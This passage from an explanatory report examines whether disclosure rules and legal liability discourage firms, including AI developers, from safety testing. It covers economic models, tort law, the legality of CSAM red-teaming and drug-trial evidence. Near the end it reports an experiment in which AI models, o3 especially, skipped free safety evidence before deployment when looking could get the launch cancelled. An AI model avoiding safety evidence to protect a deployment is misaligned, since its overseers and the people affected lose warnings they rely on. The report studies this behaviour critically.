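A government body that tested AI models itself would have the same role as the inspectors. If it found nothing wrong with a model, customers might trust the model more, whether or not the developer had done any tests. This would matter most if the official tests were good enough to reassure people but not to replace the developer's own.

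The result also depends on who receives the money when a firm gets caught. In Dahm and colleagues' model, the fine doesn't go to the customers. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies a seller who, if caught hiding an estimate of an item's value, must pay the buyer a multiple of what the buyer overpaid. In this model, raising the damages or the chance of detection makes the seller disclose less often.

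According to Dye, buyers will pay a silent seller more if the purchase comes with a possible claim for damages. In the apple example, where half the sellers have counted their apples, an unlabelled box sells for the price of about 41 apples if there is no penalty. Now suppose that buyers discover one hidden count in four, and that the seller must then pay twice what the buyer overpaid. Under Dye's formula, an unlabelled box now sells for the price of about 45 apples. Sellers with 42, 43 or 44 apples, who would have labelled their boxes without the penalty, do better to say nothing.

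This result holds only if the average penalty, counting sellers who are never caught, is less than the overpayment. If it is higher, a seller with a low count makes more money by revealing it.

In Dye's basic model, sellers receive information by chance, but Dye points out that a seller can escape liability either by disclosing what he knows or by not acquiring the information. In the apple example, damages make ignorance more attractive. A seller can expect to gain the price of about 17 apples by counting if there is no penalty, about 10 with the damages just described, and nothing once the average penalty equals the overpayment. A seller who never counts pays no damages and still gets the higher price for an unlabelled box.

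Damages would probably affect an AI developer in this way only when the people harmed are its customers. Victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model usually haven't bought the model, so giving them a right to compensation wouldn't raise its price. A penalty for hiding that kind of danger would work more like the fine.

### When rivals read the results

A published result also reaches competitors. *Welfare Effects of Endogenous Information Acquisition and Disclosure in Duopoly Markets* (Miwa, 2016) models two firms that each pay for information about demand in their industry and then decide how much to produce. If a firm must publish what it learns, its rival uses the information too, so the firm buys less accurate information. By Miwa's formulas, extra accuracy is worth less than half as much to a firm that publishes as to one that doesn't when the two products are almost interchangeable,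 and the same when they don't compete. The loss of accuracy can be large enough to make mandatory disclosure worse for society overall.

Miwa notes that Ganuza and Jansen found the opposite in a similar market where each firm was uncertain about its own costs. There, disclosure made firms gather more information. A safety test is more like information about a firm's own costs, since it concerns one developer's model and not the whole market. But a published test may also show rivals how to run it or which safeguards failed, which would give each developer less reason to pay for one itself. The effect of competition on safety testing could therefore go either way.

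### When a bad result costs more than lost sales

In all of these models except those with fines or damages, news of a danger hurts the firm only by lowering what customers will pay. An AI developer that finds a danger may also have to delay a release or build safeguards. The worked example with products that cause harm of either $0 or $6 can include such a cost. The extension below is a new calculation, not part of Polinsky and Shavell's analysis.

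Suppose that a firm which discloses a harm of $6 must also bear a fixed loss, L. Half the firms that test will get this result, so the average loss is L/2. Under mandatory disclosure, the value of a test, before its cost and in thousands of dollars, falls from 2.25 to

value of a test = 2.25 − L/2

If L is $2,500, a test is worth $1,000 to the firm, and 50 firms in every 1,000 test instead of 112. If L is more than $4,500, a test has negative value to the firm, so no firm would run one even if it were free.

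This assumes that the firm can't avoid the loss by withdrawing the product. A harmful product earns only $4,000 in the example, so a firm that could drop it at no further cost would never lose more than that. A test would then always be worth at least $250, and a few firms with very cheap tests would keep testing. The value of a test can fall below zero only if the firm stands to lose more than the product's earnings. An order to stop training could cause such a loss for an AI developer, because it would also delay later models.

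The firm's loss, L, is not necessarily a loss to society. If L is money spent on safeguards that prevent accidents, the test becomes more valuable to the public, while the firm has less reason to run it.

If only publication triggers the loss, a firm under voluntary disclosure can avoid it by not publishing, so 377 firms in 1,000 still test, as before. But a developer's own safety framework can trigger the loss even if the developer never publishes the result. In that case, with L at $4,500, about 241 firms in 1,000 would test under the voluntary rule and none under the mandatory one. A framework can therefore discourage testing even where no law requires disclosure.

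Frameworks also encourage testing, because a developer that skipped a listed test would break a public promise. The incentive to stay ignorant is stronger for dangers the framework doesn't list and for tests whose thoroughness it leaves to the developer.

When the harm falls on people other than the buyers, demand may respond little to a test result. The firm's decision to test then depends more on the triggered loss, and even a small loss can stop it from testing.

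## Does legal liability punish the firm that tested?

If a product injures someone, a bad result from the firm's own test may help the victim win a lawsuit, or win more money. A firm that never ran the test has no such result for the victim's lawyers to find. Fear of lawsuits could therefore discourage testing even where no law requires firms to publish the results.

### What a test record does in court

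In most American injury cases, the victim must show negligence, meaning that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the firm must pay for the harm it caused however careful it was. Discovery, the process in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, is in effect a disclosure duty that begins only when someone sues. The firm must hand over the test results it has, but not results it never obtained.

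Test records can help a victim prove that a product caused the injury, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. They can also show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish. He writes that such a record "creates attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys". He expects the problem to be worse in AI than in cars or chemicals, because makers of those products also answer to regulators who can order recalls or demand tests.

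A firm can also point to its test records as proof of care. OpenAI has defended itself this way in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in its chatbot, ChatGPT. His family's complaint, as Ramakrishnan quotes it, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into one week, and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

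These are the two sides' claims, not a court's findings. By September 2026 people had filed at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), and the chatbot company Character.AI had settled several that January. A settlement ends a case before a jury can weigh the tests. Most viable injury claims settle, and the rest can take years, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Developers may therefore wait a long time to learn how juries treat their test records.

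Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, people can claim compensation for harm from defective software. If red-teaming has shown a company that its AI tool produces harmful output, a court may be more likely to find the tool defective, according to the law firm CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*. CMS says the company can't be sure of keeping the report out of court as confidential legal advice. Using Slovenian law as an example, it expects a court to ask whether the company ran the tests to get advice about its liability. Keeping no records is also risky for developers of the most powerful models, because the EU's AI Act requires them to document such tests.

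### Whether ignorance is a defence

In negligence cases, courts usually ask what the firm knew or should have known. What it should have known is called constructive knowledge, and it covers whatever a reasonably careful firm would have found out. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 case that Ramakrishnan cites, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that nobody should take it. In principle, a firm gains no protection from liability by skipping an obvious test, but the victim has to show what the test would have found, perhaps years later and after the developer has withdrawn the model.

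A plaintiff can more easily show that a firm should have run a test if the firm's rivals run it. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. They add that victims usually can't recover damages for unforeseeable harm, but that many AI companies acknowledge the possibility of serious misuse. A developer whose safety framework lists cyberattacks as a risk can hardly say that it had no reason to test for them.

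Product makers also have a duty to warn buyers of dangers. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts follow, treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing before the sale would have revealed. After the sale, according to the restatement, most duties to warn arise when new information reaches the seller, and courts have traditionally required only makers of prescription drugs and medical devices to keep testing and monitoring. Ignorance therefore protects most firms better after a product's release than before it. But an AI developer that runs its model on its own computers can see how people use it, so a court might expect the developer to keep monitoring.

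American courts disagree about whether a firm has a separate duty to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said that they must test their products. Courts in some states, including Pennsylvania, don't accept failure to test as a separate claim. The victim must show that the product was defective or the warning inadequate, and can use the lack of testing only to support that claim. Product liability may not apply to AI models, though the general duty to take reasonable care applies either way. Van der Merwe and colleagues reported in 2024 that courts mostly did not count software as a product unless it was part of a physical one.

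Some laws punish only those who act knowingly, but under a doctrine called wilful blindness, courts can treat people who deliberately avoid the facts as if they knew them. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known about the patent. Under the Court's test, a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A developer might meet both conditions if it saw alarming early results and ordered its staff to stop testing, but it doesn't meet them if it skips a test for a danger it thinks unlikely.

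Ignorance probably helps a firm most against punitive damages. Courts typically award these when a defendant consciously disregarded a known and substantial risk, and a failed safety test is strong evidence that the firm knew of the risk. But the older wording that Ramakrishnan quotes also covers "reckless indifference to the rights of others", which might fit a company that refused its own staff's requests for tests. He thinks this helps explain why families suing OpenAI have alleged rushed testing, since the size of an award often depends on how badly the company seems to have behaved.

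Overall, a firm is better off in court if it tested and the product passed, or if it found a fault and fixed it, than if it never tested. It is worse off if it found a fault and sold the product anyway. Because a firm has to decide whether to test before it knows the result, it will be most reluctant to test for dangers it doesn't know how to fix.

### Negligence and strict liability in Polinsky and Shavell's model

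Earlier writers on disclosure had left out liability. Polinsky and Shavell added it to their model and found that strict liability and negligence have different effects.

In the negligence version of the model, courts know how much care a firm should take. Suppose a firm can spend $1 a copy on care, which lowers the expected harm from $5 to $3, and courts require it to do so. A firm that spends the $1 owes victims nothing, but a firm that doesn't can expect to pay $5 a copy. Every firm therefore takes the required care. Customers bear the remaining $3 of harm, so they still want to know how dangerous each product is, and a bad test result still reduces the firm's sales. The disclosure duty discourages testing exactly as it does without liability, and either disclosure rule may be better overall.

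Under strict liability, the firm compensates customers in full for harm, so customers don't care how harmful the product is. The worked example, again a new calculation, assumes harm is equally likely to be $0 or $6 and shows how strict liability affects the value of a test.

| What the firm knows | Cost of compensation per copy | Price | Copies sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the average | $3 | $6.50 | 3,500 | $12,250 |
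| The product is harmless | $0 | $5 | 5,000 | $25,000 |
| The product causes harm of $6 | $6 | $8 | 2,000 | $4,000 |

A firm that tests earns $14,500 on average, so the test is worth $2,250, whether or not the firm has to publish the result. Customers would ignore a published result, but the firm gains from testing because it learns how much compensation each sale will cost and can set its price accordingly. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the two disclosure rules are equivalent under strict liability.

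A test is also worth $2,250 under mandatory disclosure without liability, because a firm earns the same whether customers subtract the expected harm from the price they will pay or the firm pays for the harm afterwards. Strict liability thus removes the difference between the disclosure rules, but in the example only 112 firms in 1,000 test, compared with 377 under voluntary disclosure without liability.

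Strict liability can even make a firm want to disclose that its product is dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell consider products that customers can use more safely if they know the risk, such as a drug that causes fewer side effects when taken with meals. If courts deny compensation to careless customers, the firm does better by telling customers how dangerous the product is, so that they take the right precautions.

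Both results leave out Ramakrishnan's concern. Polinsky and Shavell assume that firms choose their level of care before they can test, that courts never make mistakes about care, and that victims under strict liability always receive full compensation. Under these assumptions, a test record can't change the outcome of a lawsuit. They also consider only carelessness in making a product, not a careless failure to disclose its dangers.

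Suppose, in the same example, that the harm falls on outsiders, such as victims of cyberattacks, and that customers ignore it. The firm is strictly liable, but only half the victims can prove which product harmed them. A firm that doesn't test expects to pay $1.50 a copy in damages and earns about $18,060. If a test record made no difference in court, a firm that tested would earn about $18,630 on average, so the test would be worth about $560. If the record let every victim prove their case, the firm would earn only $14,500 on average, about $3,560 less than without the test, and would refuse even a free one. The test is no longer worth anything to the firm once the record raises the share of victims who can prove their case from 50 percent to about 56 percent.

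The test would pay for itself, however, if the firm could then remove the harm completely for less than about $13,900. Liability therefore discourages testing mainly when a danger is expensive or impossible to fix. AI developers could easily be in that position, since a model's dangerous abilities may be hard to separate from its useful ones.

### What lawyers recommend for AI developers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for the most advanced AI, argues that a model may do harm through behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. A court applying negligence could not then identify a precaution the developer should have taken. If he is right, developers would not be liable in negligence for harm from the dangers they understood least.

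Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that releasing a model with a large unexplained risk can itself be careless. He cites a 1951 English case about a passer-by hit by a cricket ball, in which one judge said that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. All the developers he looked at said they had taken reasonable precautions.

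He defends negligence as the main basis for liability, with reservations. He argues that strict liability would only partly solve the problem of test records, because proof that a firm knew of a danger would still bring punitive damages and perhaps larger awards for pain and suffering. It could also make the problem worse, because victims who don't have to prove carelessness mostly need to prove causation, so evidence of causation becomes more dangerous to the firm.

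Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing whether to let people download a model or use it only through the developer's own servers. The developer can keep logs on its servers, which would help the victim of a cyberattack show that the attacker used this model. Anyone can run a downloaded copy without leaving such records. Both kinds of liability therefore give the developer a reason to allow downloads, the riskier choice. Under negligence, though, a jury may find that choice careless.

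Strict liability is also limited because a developer can't pay more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The table shows his figures and the expected losses calculated from them.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss of assets | Total cost to developer under strict liability |
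|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Society would benefit from the comprehensive measures, which cut the expected harm from $2 billion to $200 million for an extra $190 million. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic ones. Under negligence, it might escape liability by doing more, and Ramakrishnan says this gives it a significant incentive to choose either of the stronger options. His figures support this only for the advanced measures, which would cost the developer $50 million in total if they were certain to satisfy a court, compared with $60 million for the basic ones. The comprehensive measures would cost $200 million even if they removed all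 liability, so the developer would still prefer the basic ones.

If testing is part of reasonable care, a negligence rule rewards it in the same way. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can then urge its leaders to follow good testing practice because it might save the company from ruin, an argument they couldn't make under strict liability.

He also proposes changing negligence law so that developers benefit less from ignorance. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Victims would then depend less on finding a damaging test report, and a developer that had run no tests would have little evidence of care to show the jury.

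Ramakrishnan doesn't think any change in liability would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that injury law was the best way to regulate AI. By 2026 he had concluded that the law must also require developers to investigate the risks of their models, because dangerous capabilities were emerging and liability discouraged developers from studying them.

### When the test itself is illegal

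A few tests are legally risky whatever the result. The clearest case is testing whether an image model can produce sexual images of children. In late December 2025, xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok, and users soon got it to undress people in photographs, including children. In a New York Times commentary, republished by CNA as *There's one easy solution to the AI porn problem*, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn used the episode to argue for a change in the law.

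To test a model's safeguards against generating sexual images of children, red-teamers must try as hard as a malicious user would to get past them. If they succeed, they have produced an illegal image. Pfefferkorn notes that producing and possessing such images are serious crimes in the United States, with no exception for research or testing. Developers still need to test after removing these images from the training data, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography can combine the two. A developer that skips thorough testing to avoid prosecution risks a scandal like xAI's.

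Only law enforcement can legally generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to a table covering actors in the United States and elsewhere in Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*. Even the hotlines that receive reports of abuse may not generate it. A developer that avoids testing whether its model can produce CSAM for this reason isn't strategically ignorant in the usual sense, since the law would deter it even if the result could stay secret. But a less scrupulous developer can also use the law as a respectable excuse for not testing.

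Arkansas exempts good-faith testing from its law on AI-generated child sexual abuse images, but that doesn't protect testers from stricter federal law, as Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) points out. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow exemption for responsible testing. She has found some politicians reluctant to appear to favour Big Tech, and she acknowledges that careless testers might leak images or that offenders might claim to be testers. She cites cybersecurity as a precedent. Researchers in that field long feared prosecution for probing software, and in 2022 the Justice Department announced a policy of not prosecuting those who did so in good faith.

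AI developers may close the accounts of outside researchers whose testing breaks their usage rules, or take legal action against them, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024).

Britain has gone further than the United States in protecting testers. When the House of Lords debated a proposal to do so in November 2025, one speaker said that developers "face significant legal jeopardy from testing" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Pfefferkorn wrote soon afterwards that Britain had already enacted the change, but the bill did not become law until 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026).

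The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorise chosen organisations to test AI systems and gives them a defence to specified offences. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images of adults made without their consent, according to Hanson (2025), *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. Authorised testers may also be allowed to possess software built to generate abuse images, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The government kept in reserve a power to fine testers who seriously break the safety conditions.

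Developers can't rely on the defence yet. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the provision is in force but the government is still working out how to apply it.

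## Has compulsory disclosure reduced testing in practice?

The models predict that a firm will test less if it must publish its results. To check this directly, a researcher would compare the number of tests firms ran before and after a disclosure law with the number run by similar firms that the law didn't cover. The researcher would also have to show why testing fell. A disclosure law usually covers a firm's rivals too, and a firm may run fewer tests because it has read their results.

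Drug trials are useful for studying this question because commercial databases record when companies start and stop them. The American disclosure rule on lead paint in houses is closer to the situation in the models, but studies of it measured testing by buyers rather than by the sellers who must disclose.

### Drug trials after the 2007 law

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve it. Phase 1 checks its safety in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 looks for signs that it works in several hundred patients, and phase 3 seeks to confirm this in up to 3,000. In 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA), which required companies to publish the detailed designs and results of their trials from phase 2 onward, including unsuccessful ones.

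Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, followed 6,537 new-drug projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012. They counted a project as suspended if the company said so, or if it reported no progress for more than four or five years, depending on the phase. Companies suspended about 11 percent of projects in an average year. After the law, the yearly rate was 4.7 percentage points higher, allowing for differences between companies, diseases and trial phases, and for project features such as age.

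The financial crisis began at about the same time, so this rise doesn't show that the law had any effect. Hsu and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares how much an outcome changed in two groups when a new law affected one more than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies in both groups suspended 10 percent of projects a year before a law. Afterwards, they suspend 13 percent in the group the law hardly affected and 15 percent in the group it affected most. Researchers would attribute the three-point rise found in both groups to the crisis or some other shared cause, and the other two points to the law. This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

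Hsu and colleagues based the less affected group in their comparison on an earlier change in medical publishing. In 2004 a committee of medical journal editors announced that their journals would accept only trials registered in a public database. University researchers need to publish, so Hsu and colleagues expected that by 2007 companies could already learn a good deal about the diseases that universities studied heavily. They expected the new law to add more information about diseases that mainly companies studied.

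Suspensions rose more for diseases where companies ran a larger share of the trials. The estimates imply that the rise was 2.7 points greater for a disease where companies ran every trial than for one where they ran none. A more typical difference of 20 points in the companies' share is associated with an extra half a point a year, which is 5 percent of the average suspension rate, and with companies starting 6.5 percent fewer new phase 2 and phase 3 projects.

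Suspensions had been rising slowly since 2004, so the two groups may already have been diverging. Hsu and colleagues reran the comparison allowing for moderate differences of this kind and still found a rise after the law. The rise also remained when they checked for the effects of the financial crisis.

### Learning from rivals or fear of publishing

Hsu and colleagues think companies gave up on drugs because they learned from each other's failures. They cite an estimate that 96 percent of drug projects fail, so published results are mostly bad news, and a company reading them may drop its own similar drug. Before the law, a company was less likely to suspend a project after its rivals had suspended theirs, probably because it had less competition. After the law, rivals' suspensions made it more likely to stop, especially if it had made little progress with its own drugs and the rivals had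 made more.

A company that behaves like this knows more about its drug's chances than it did before the law, and it has saved the cost of a trial that would probably have failed, so it isn't strategically ignorant.

Companies may also have run fewer trials because they feared having to publish their own results, but the main comparison is badly suited to detecting this. Every company had to publish, whatever disease it worked on. If this made all of them run fewer trials, the drop would appear in both groups and the method would subtract it along with the effects of the financial crisis. If companies feared publication more where most of their rivals were other companies, the comparison would pick up that fear but couldn't by itself separate it from learning. Hsu and colleagues also checked whether publicity had merely stopped companies from manipulating their results. The effect was still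 strong among companies that seemed less likely to cheat, but the researchers couldn't rule this explanation out.

Companies developing new drugs also have little to gain from strategic ignorance. They can't sell a new drug without trials, and they must give the FDA all the relevant data whether or not the public sees them. The medical device maker in Schweizer's model is in the same position. A drug already on the market is different, because a new trial might reduce its existing sales.

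The law was also weaker than it sounds. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues (2025) report in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that its deadlines for posting results were vague and that regulators didn't enforce them. Only 39.5 percent of the trials the law covered had results online within a year. The law also exempted trials of drugs that the FDA never approved, which must include a large share of the failures. Hsu and colleagues found that the submission rate for detailed results eventually reached about 70 percent, so many companies may have published late or without having to. Still, it is hard to tell how many of the failures that companies supposedly learned from became public because of the law.

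The exemption also let a company keep a bad result private by abandoning the drug. Some of the extra suspensions could have happened for this reason, although a company would normally drop a failing drug anyway.

Fewer trials need not be a loss, as Shavell's work on wasteful testing showed. Hsu and colleagues found that drugs from companies in the more affected diseases later had fewer reports of serious side effects. But they also estimate that patients would have lost 7.6 million fewer years of life to illness and disability if diseases with slow growth in projects had received as much investment as those with fast growth. They had no data on drug prices and don't judge whether the law was good for society overall.

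### Drug trials after the 2017 rule

A stricter rule took effect in January 2017, requiring companies to post results within a year of a trial's end, even if the FDA never approved the drug. Cunningham and colleagues compared company-run trials from before and after the change.

| Company-run trials | 2010–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful phase 2 trials with results public within two years | 85% | 92% |
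| Unsuccessful phase 2 trials with results public within two years | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a phase 2 trial | about 700 days | about 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed within a year by another trial of the same drug | almost 70% | under 50% |
| Average sites in a phase 2 cancer trial after two years | about 8 | under 4 |

Before 2017, companies published results from successful trials much sooner than results from unsuccessful ones. Dye's explanation of why unravelling stops depends on this selective silence, which the rule reduced. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, because the unsuccessful group includes inconclusive trials and trials that companies stopped early. But many of the extra results appeared at or just after the one-year deadline, and most of them came from unsuccessful trials, which suggests that companies had been withholding them.

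Companies also tested less intensively than before. They took longer over phase 2 trials, waited longer before starting the next trial, and opened fewer sites, which are the hospitals and clinics that recruit and treat patients. A trial with fewer sites usually collects less data, or collects it more slowly.

Among universities and other non-commercial sponsors, the share of phase 2 trials with results public within two years rose from around 20 percent to around 60 percent, but their trials slowed much less than companies' trials, if at all. If the work of complying with the rule had caused the delays, these sponsors should have slowed down as well. The difference suggests that companies had a commercial motive, which could be either a wish to learn from rivals or a fear of publishing.

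Cunningham and colleagues argue that companies were waiting to read each other's results. Drugs that act on the body in the same way tend to succeed or fail together, so a company can learn from a rival's trial of a similar drug. The average monthly chance that a company would start a phase 2 trial was about 1 percent. It was 1.65 percentage points higher after a one-standard-deviation increase in successes with similar drugs, and 1.17 points lower after a one-standard-deviation increase in failures. But for drugs that treated the same conditions, and so might compete for the same patients, a rival's success discouraged new trials and its failure encouraged them.

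They then counted, for each of 1,294 phase 2 cancer trials, how many trials of similar drugs had finished but not yet reported results. After 2017, companies opened fewer sites and were slower to finish when more of these results were pending. After accounting for pending results, the general drop in the chance of finishing a trial in a given month disappeared, and the drop in the number of sites shrank from about 1.5 to about 1, compared with an average of just under 4 sites per trial.

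Fear of publishing doesn't easily explain this pattern, because a company that fears its own results has the same reason to hold back however many results its rivals have pending. However, waiting for rivals may not explain the whole slowdown, since a reduction of one site per trial remains unexplained. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies kept trials small partly "to limit knowledge spillovers" to rivals. This is close to Miwa's model, in which a firm buys less accurate information if its rival will be able to use it.

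The rule may also have rewarded delay. The one-year deadline runs from the end of the trial, so a company can put off publishing by keeping the trial open. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether companies had reported false end dates, which should have shortened the recorded gap between the end of phase 2 and the start of phase 3. The gap didn't shorten, but this check wouldn't detect a company that actually ran its trial slowly.

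Most of these comparisons are between trials before and after a single date, so anything else that changed around 2017 could have contributed. Cunningham and colleagues mention rising costs and new trial technology. They also mention a revision of international guidelines for running trials, but think it was too minor to matter. Some trials that began in 2018 and 2019 would still have been running when the pandemic began. The pandemic can't explain the whole slowdown, because trials that began in 2017 were already less likely to finish quickly and the analysis of cancer trials used only months before 2020.

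Both drug studies found that companies did less testing or tested more slowly after a disclosure rule, as the models predict. This was mainly because companies can learn a lot from each other's drug tests, so publication lets them save money by waiting for other companies' results. The models of Polinsky and Shavell and of Bar-Gill and Porat leave out this effect, since in them one firm's test reveals nothing about another firm's product.

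### Lead paint in houses

The American rule on lead paint is almost the same as the duty on the homeowner who suspects water under her house. Lead damages children's brains, and lead paint was banned in homes in 1978. Since 1996, people who sell or rent out homes built before the ban have had to tell buyers and tenants about any lead paint they know of and hand over any reports they have, but they don't have to test for it. According to a fact sheet from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), owners who fail to disclose may have to pay triple damages.

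According to *Research to Move Toward Evidence-Based Recommendations for Lead Service Line Disclosure Policies* (2019), federal agencies expected demand from buyers and tenants to lead owners to test their homes for lead paint and remove any hazard, even without a duty to test. This was in effect the unravelling argument, in which an owner's silence counts as bad news. The article reports that very few homes have been inspected for lead paint, and that campaigners against lead poisoning blame the lack of a duty to test. Inspections usually happen only after a child is found to have too much lead in their blood.

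That is what the models predict, but there are other explanations. An inspection costs $600 to $1,000, and only people who have taken a five-day course, passed a test and obtained a certificate may do one for pay. According to the article, few home inspectors get certified because they can't count on enough customers. Buyers who want an inspection then struggle to get one in time and don't want to delay the purchase. With these obstacles, few homes would have had inspections even if owners could keep the results secret. The article is mainly about lead pipes, and some of its authors are from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. It gives no count of inspections and doesn't compare sellers' behaviour before and after 1996.

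The evidence on buyers is better. Zhao (2017), in *Environmental Regulation, Pollution, and Public Health*, used a national survey that revisits about 55,000 homes every two years and includes a question on whether buyers tested for lead when they bought. She compared homes built from 1975 to 1978, which the rule covers, with homes built from 1979 to 1982, which it doesn't, and looked at how the difference changed after 1996. She concluded that buyers became more aware of lead in pipes and solder as well as in paint. Zhao reports that Bae (2012), in *Reducing Environmental Risks by Information Disclosure*, found that the rule made buyers of older homes more likely to test.

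A disclosure rule can increase testing by people who don't have to disclose. The lead disclosure rule gives buyers a leaflet about lead and ten days to arrange an inspection, and a buyer who finds lead can ask for a lower price or walk away. The models concern the party that must disclose, so this doesn't contradict them, but it means that a fall in testing by sellers, if there was one, needn't have reduced the total number of tests. Buyers can rarely test more complicated products themselves. A patient can't run a drug trial, for example.

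Zhao found no measurable effect on the sale prices of older homes. If buyers had treated silence about lead as a warning, these homes should have become cheaper relative to newer ones. An owner who doesn't test therefore seems to lose little, which is the assumption behind the models that predict strategic ignorance. But Zhao points out that prices can stay steady if buyers who don't worry about lead replace those who do, and she found that families with children under six became about 15 percent less likely to live in the older homes. Homes built just before the ban probably also contain less lead paint than much older ones, so buyers had less to fear from them.

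Landlords seem to have made their properties safer after 1996, and Zhao found less lead in the blood of children in rented homes. Landlords could do this without testing, because lead paint is usually harmless while it is in good condition. A landlord who repaints a peeling wall reduces the danger without finding out whether the old paint contained lead. An owner's ignorance does little harm when the precaution is cheap and works whatever a test would have shown. Zhao cites an estimate that interim measures against lead paint cost roughly $1,200 per home, compared with $10,800 for full removal.

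### Laboratory experiments on not wanting to know

Economists have also studied wilful ignorance in the laboratory, where they can control what people stand to gain by not knowing. In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), people made choices that affected how much money they and a stranger would receive. Some could avoid learning how their choice would affect the stranger. According to *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), participants used the uncertainty as an excuse to choose selfishly while still appearing fair. Later researchers have suggested that wilful ignorance also helps people think well of themselves.

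Participants in this kind of experiment don't have to publish anything, so it doesn't test the prediction about disclosure laws. It shows that people also avoid information because it would make a profitable choice harder to justify. Managers may feel the same about a safety test, whether or not the law requires them to publish the result.

Tafveez ran an experiment that is closer to the decision a firm faces, but with AI models in place of people: GPT-5.5 and o3 from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic. Each model decided whether to deploy a system, for example in a hospital or a bank, and whether to look at safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. In one part of the study, he varied the cost of looking and whether looking could create a duty to fix any problem.

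| Share of cases in which the model looked | Free, no duty | Free, but duty to fix problems and possible delay or cancellation | Costs 60 points, no duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 32% |

The cost of looking for problems made the biggest difference, often for good reason. If every undetected problem caused a failure, looking would be worth 150 points times the chance of a problem. At a 10 percent chance, looking would be worth 15 points but cost 60.

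The duty to fix problems mainly affected o3. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, o3 looked at the evidence in 86 percent of cases, up from 40 percent. He concludes that the obligations attached to evidence were generally not why the models avoided it, and that this weakens the case for calling the behavior strategic ignorance. But o3 fits the broader definition used here quite well. It refused free information because having it might get the launch canceled, much like a firm that would lose more than sales from a bad result.

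A disclosure duty could also increase testing. When models lost 60 points for looking, adding the duty and the threat of cancellation raised the share of cases in which GPT-5.5 looked from 33 to 55 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 72 to 96 percent. Tafveez suggests that the wording made the check seem like a normal part of the procedure, though his experiment doesn't isolate this. If people in firms react similarly, a law that requires disclosure might encourage some testing by signalling that careful firms test.

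These results are weak evidence of how firms behave. The models were playing for points and did not have to publish what they found, and this part of the study used only 50 scenarios, some of which Tafveez chose because the models' decisions in them had been easy to sway.

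## Do company records show firms avoiding studies of their own products?

The drug-trial data show that companies tested less after disclosure rules, but not what their managers were thinking. Internal documents, many made public through lawsuits, sometimes reveal managers' thinking. The best-known cases mix three behaviors: never starting a study, stopping one early, and keeping a finished one secret. A firm that hides a finished study isn't strategically ignorant, and one that stops early is ignorant only of what the rest of the study would have shown.

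### Slaughterhouses that would not sell to firms that tested

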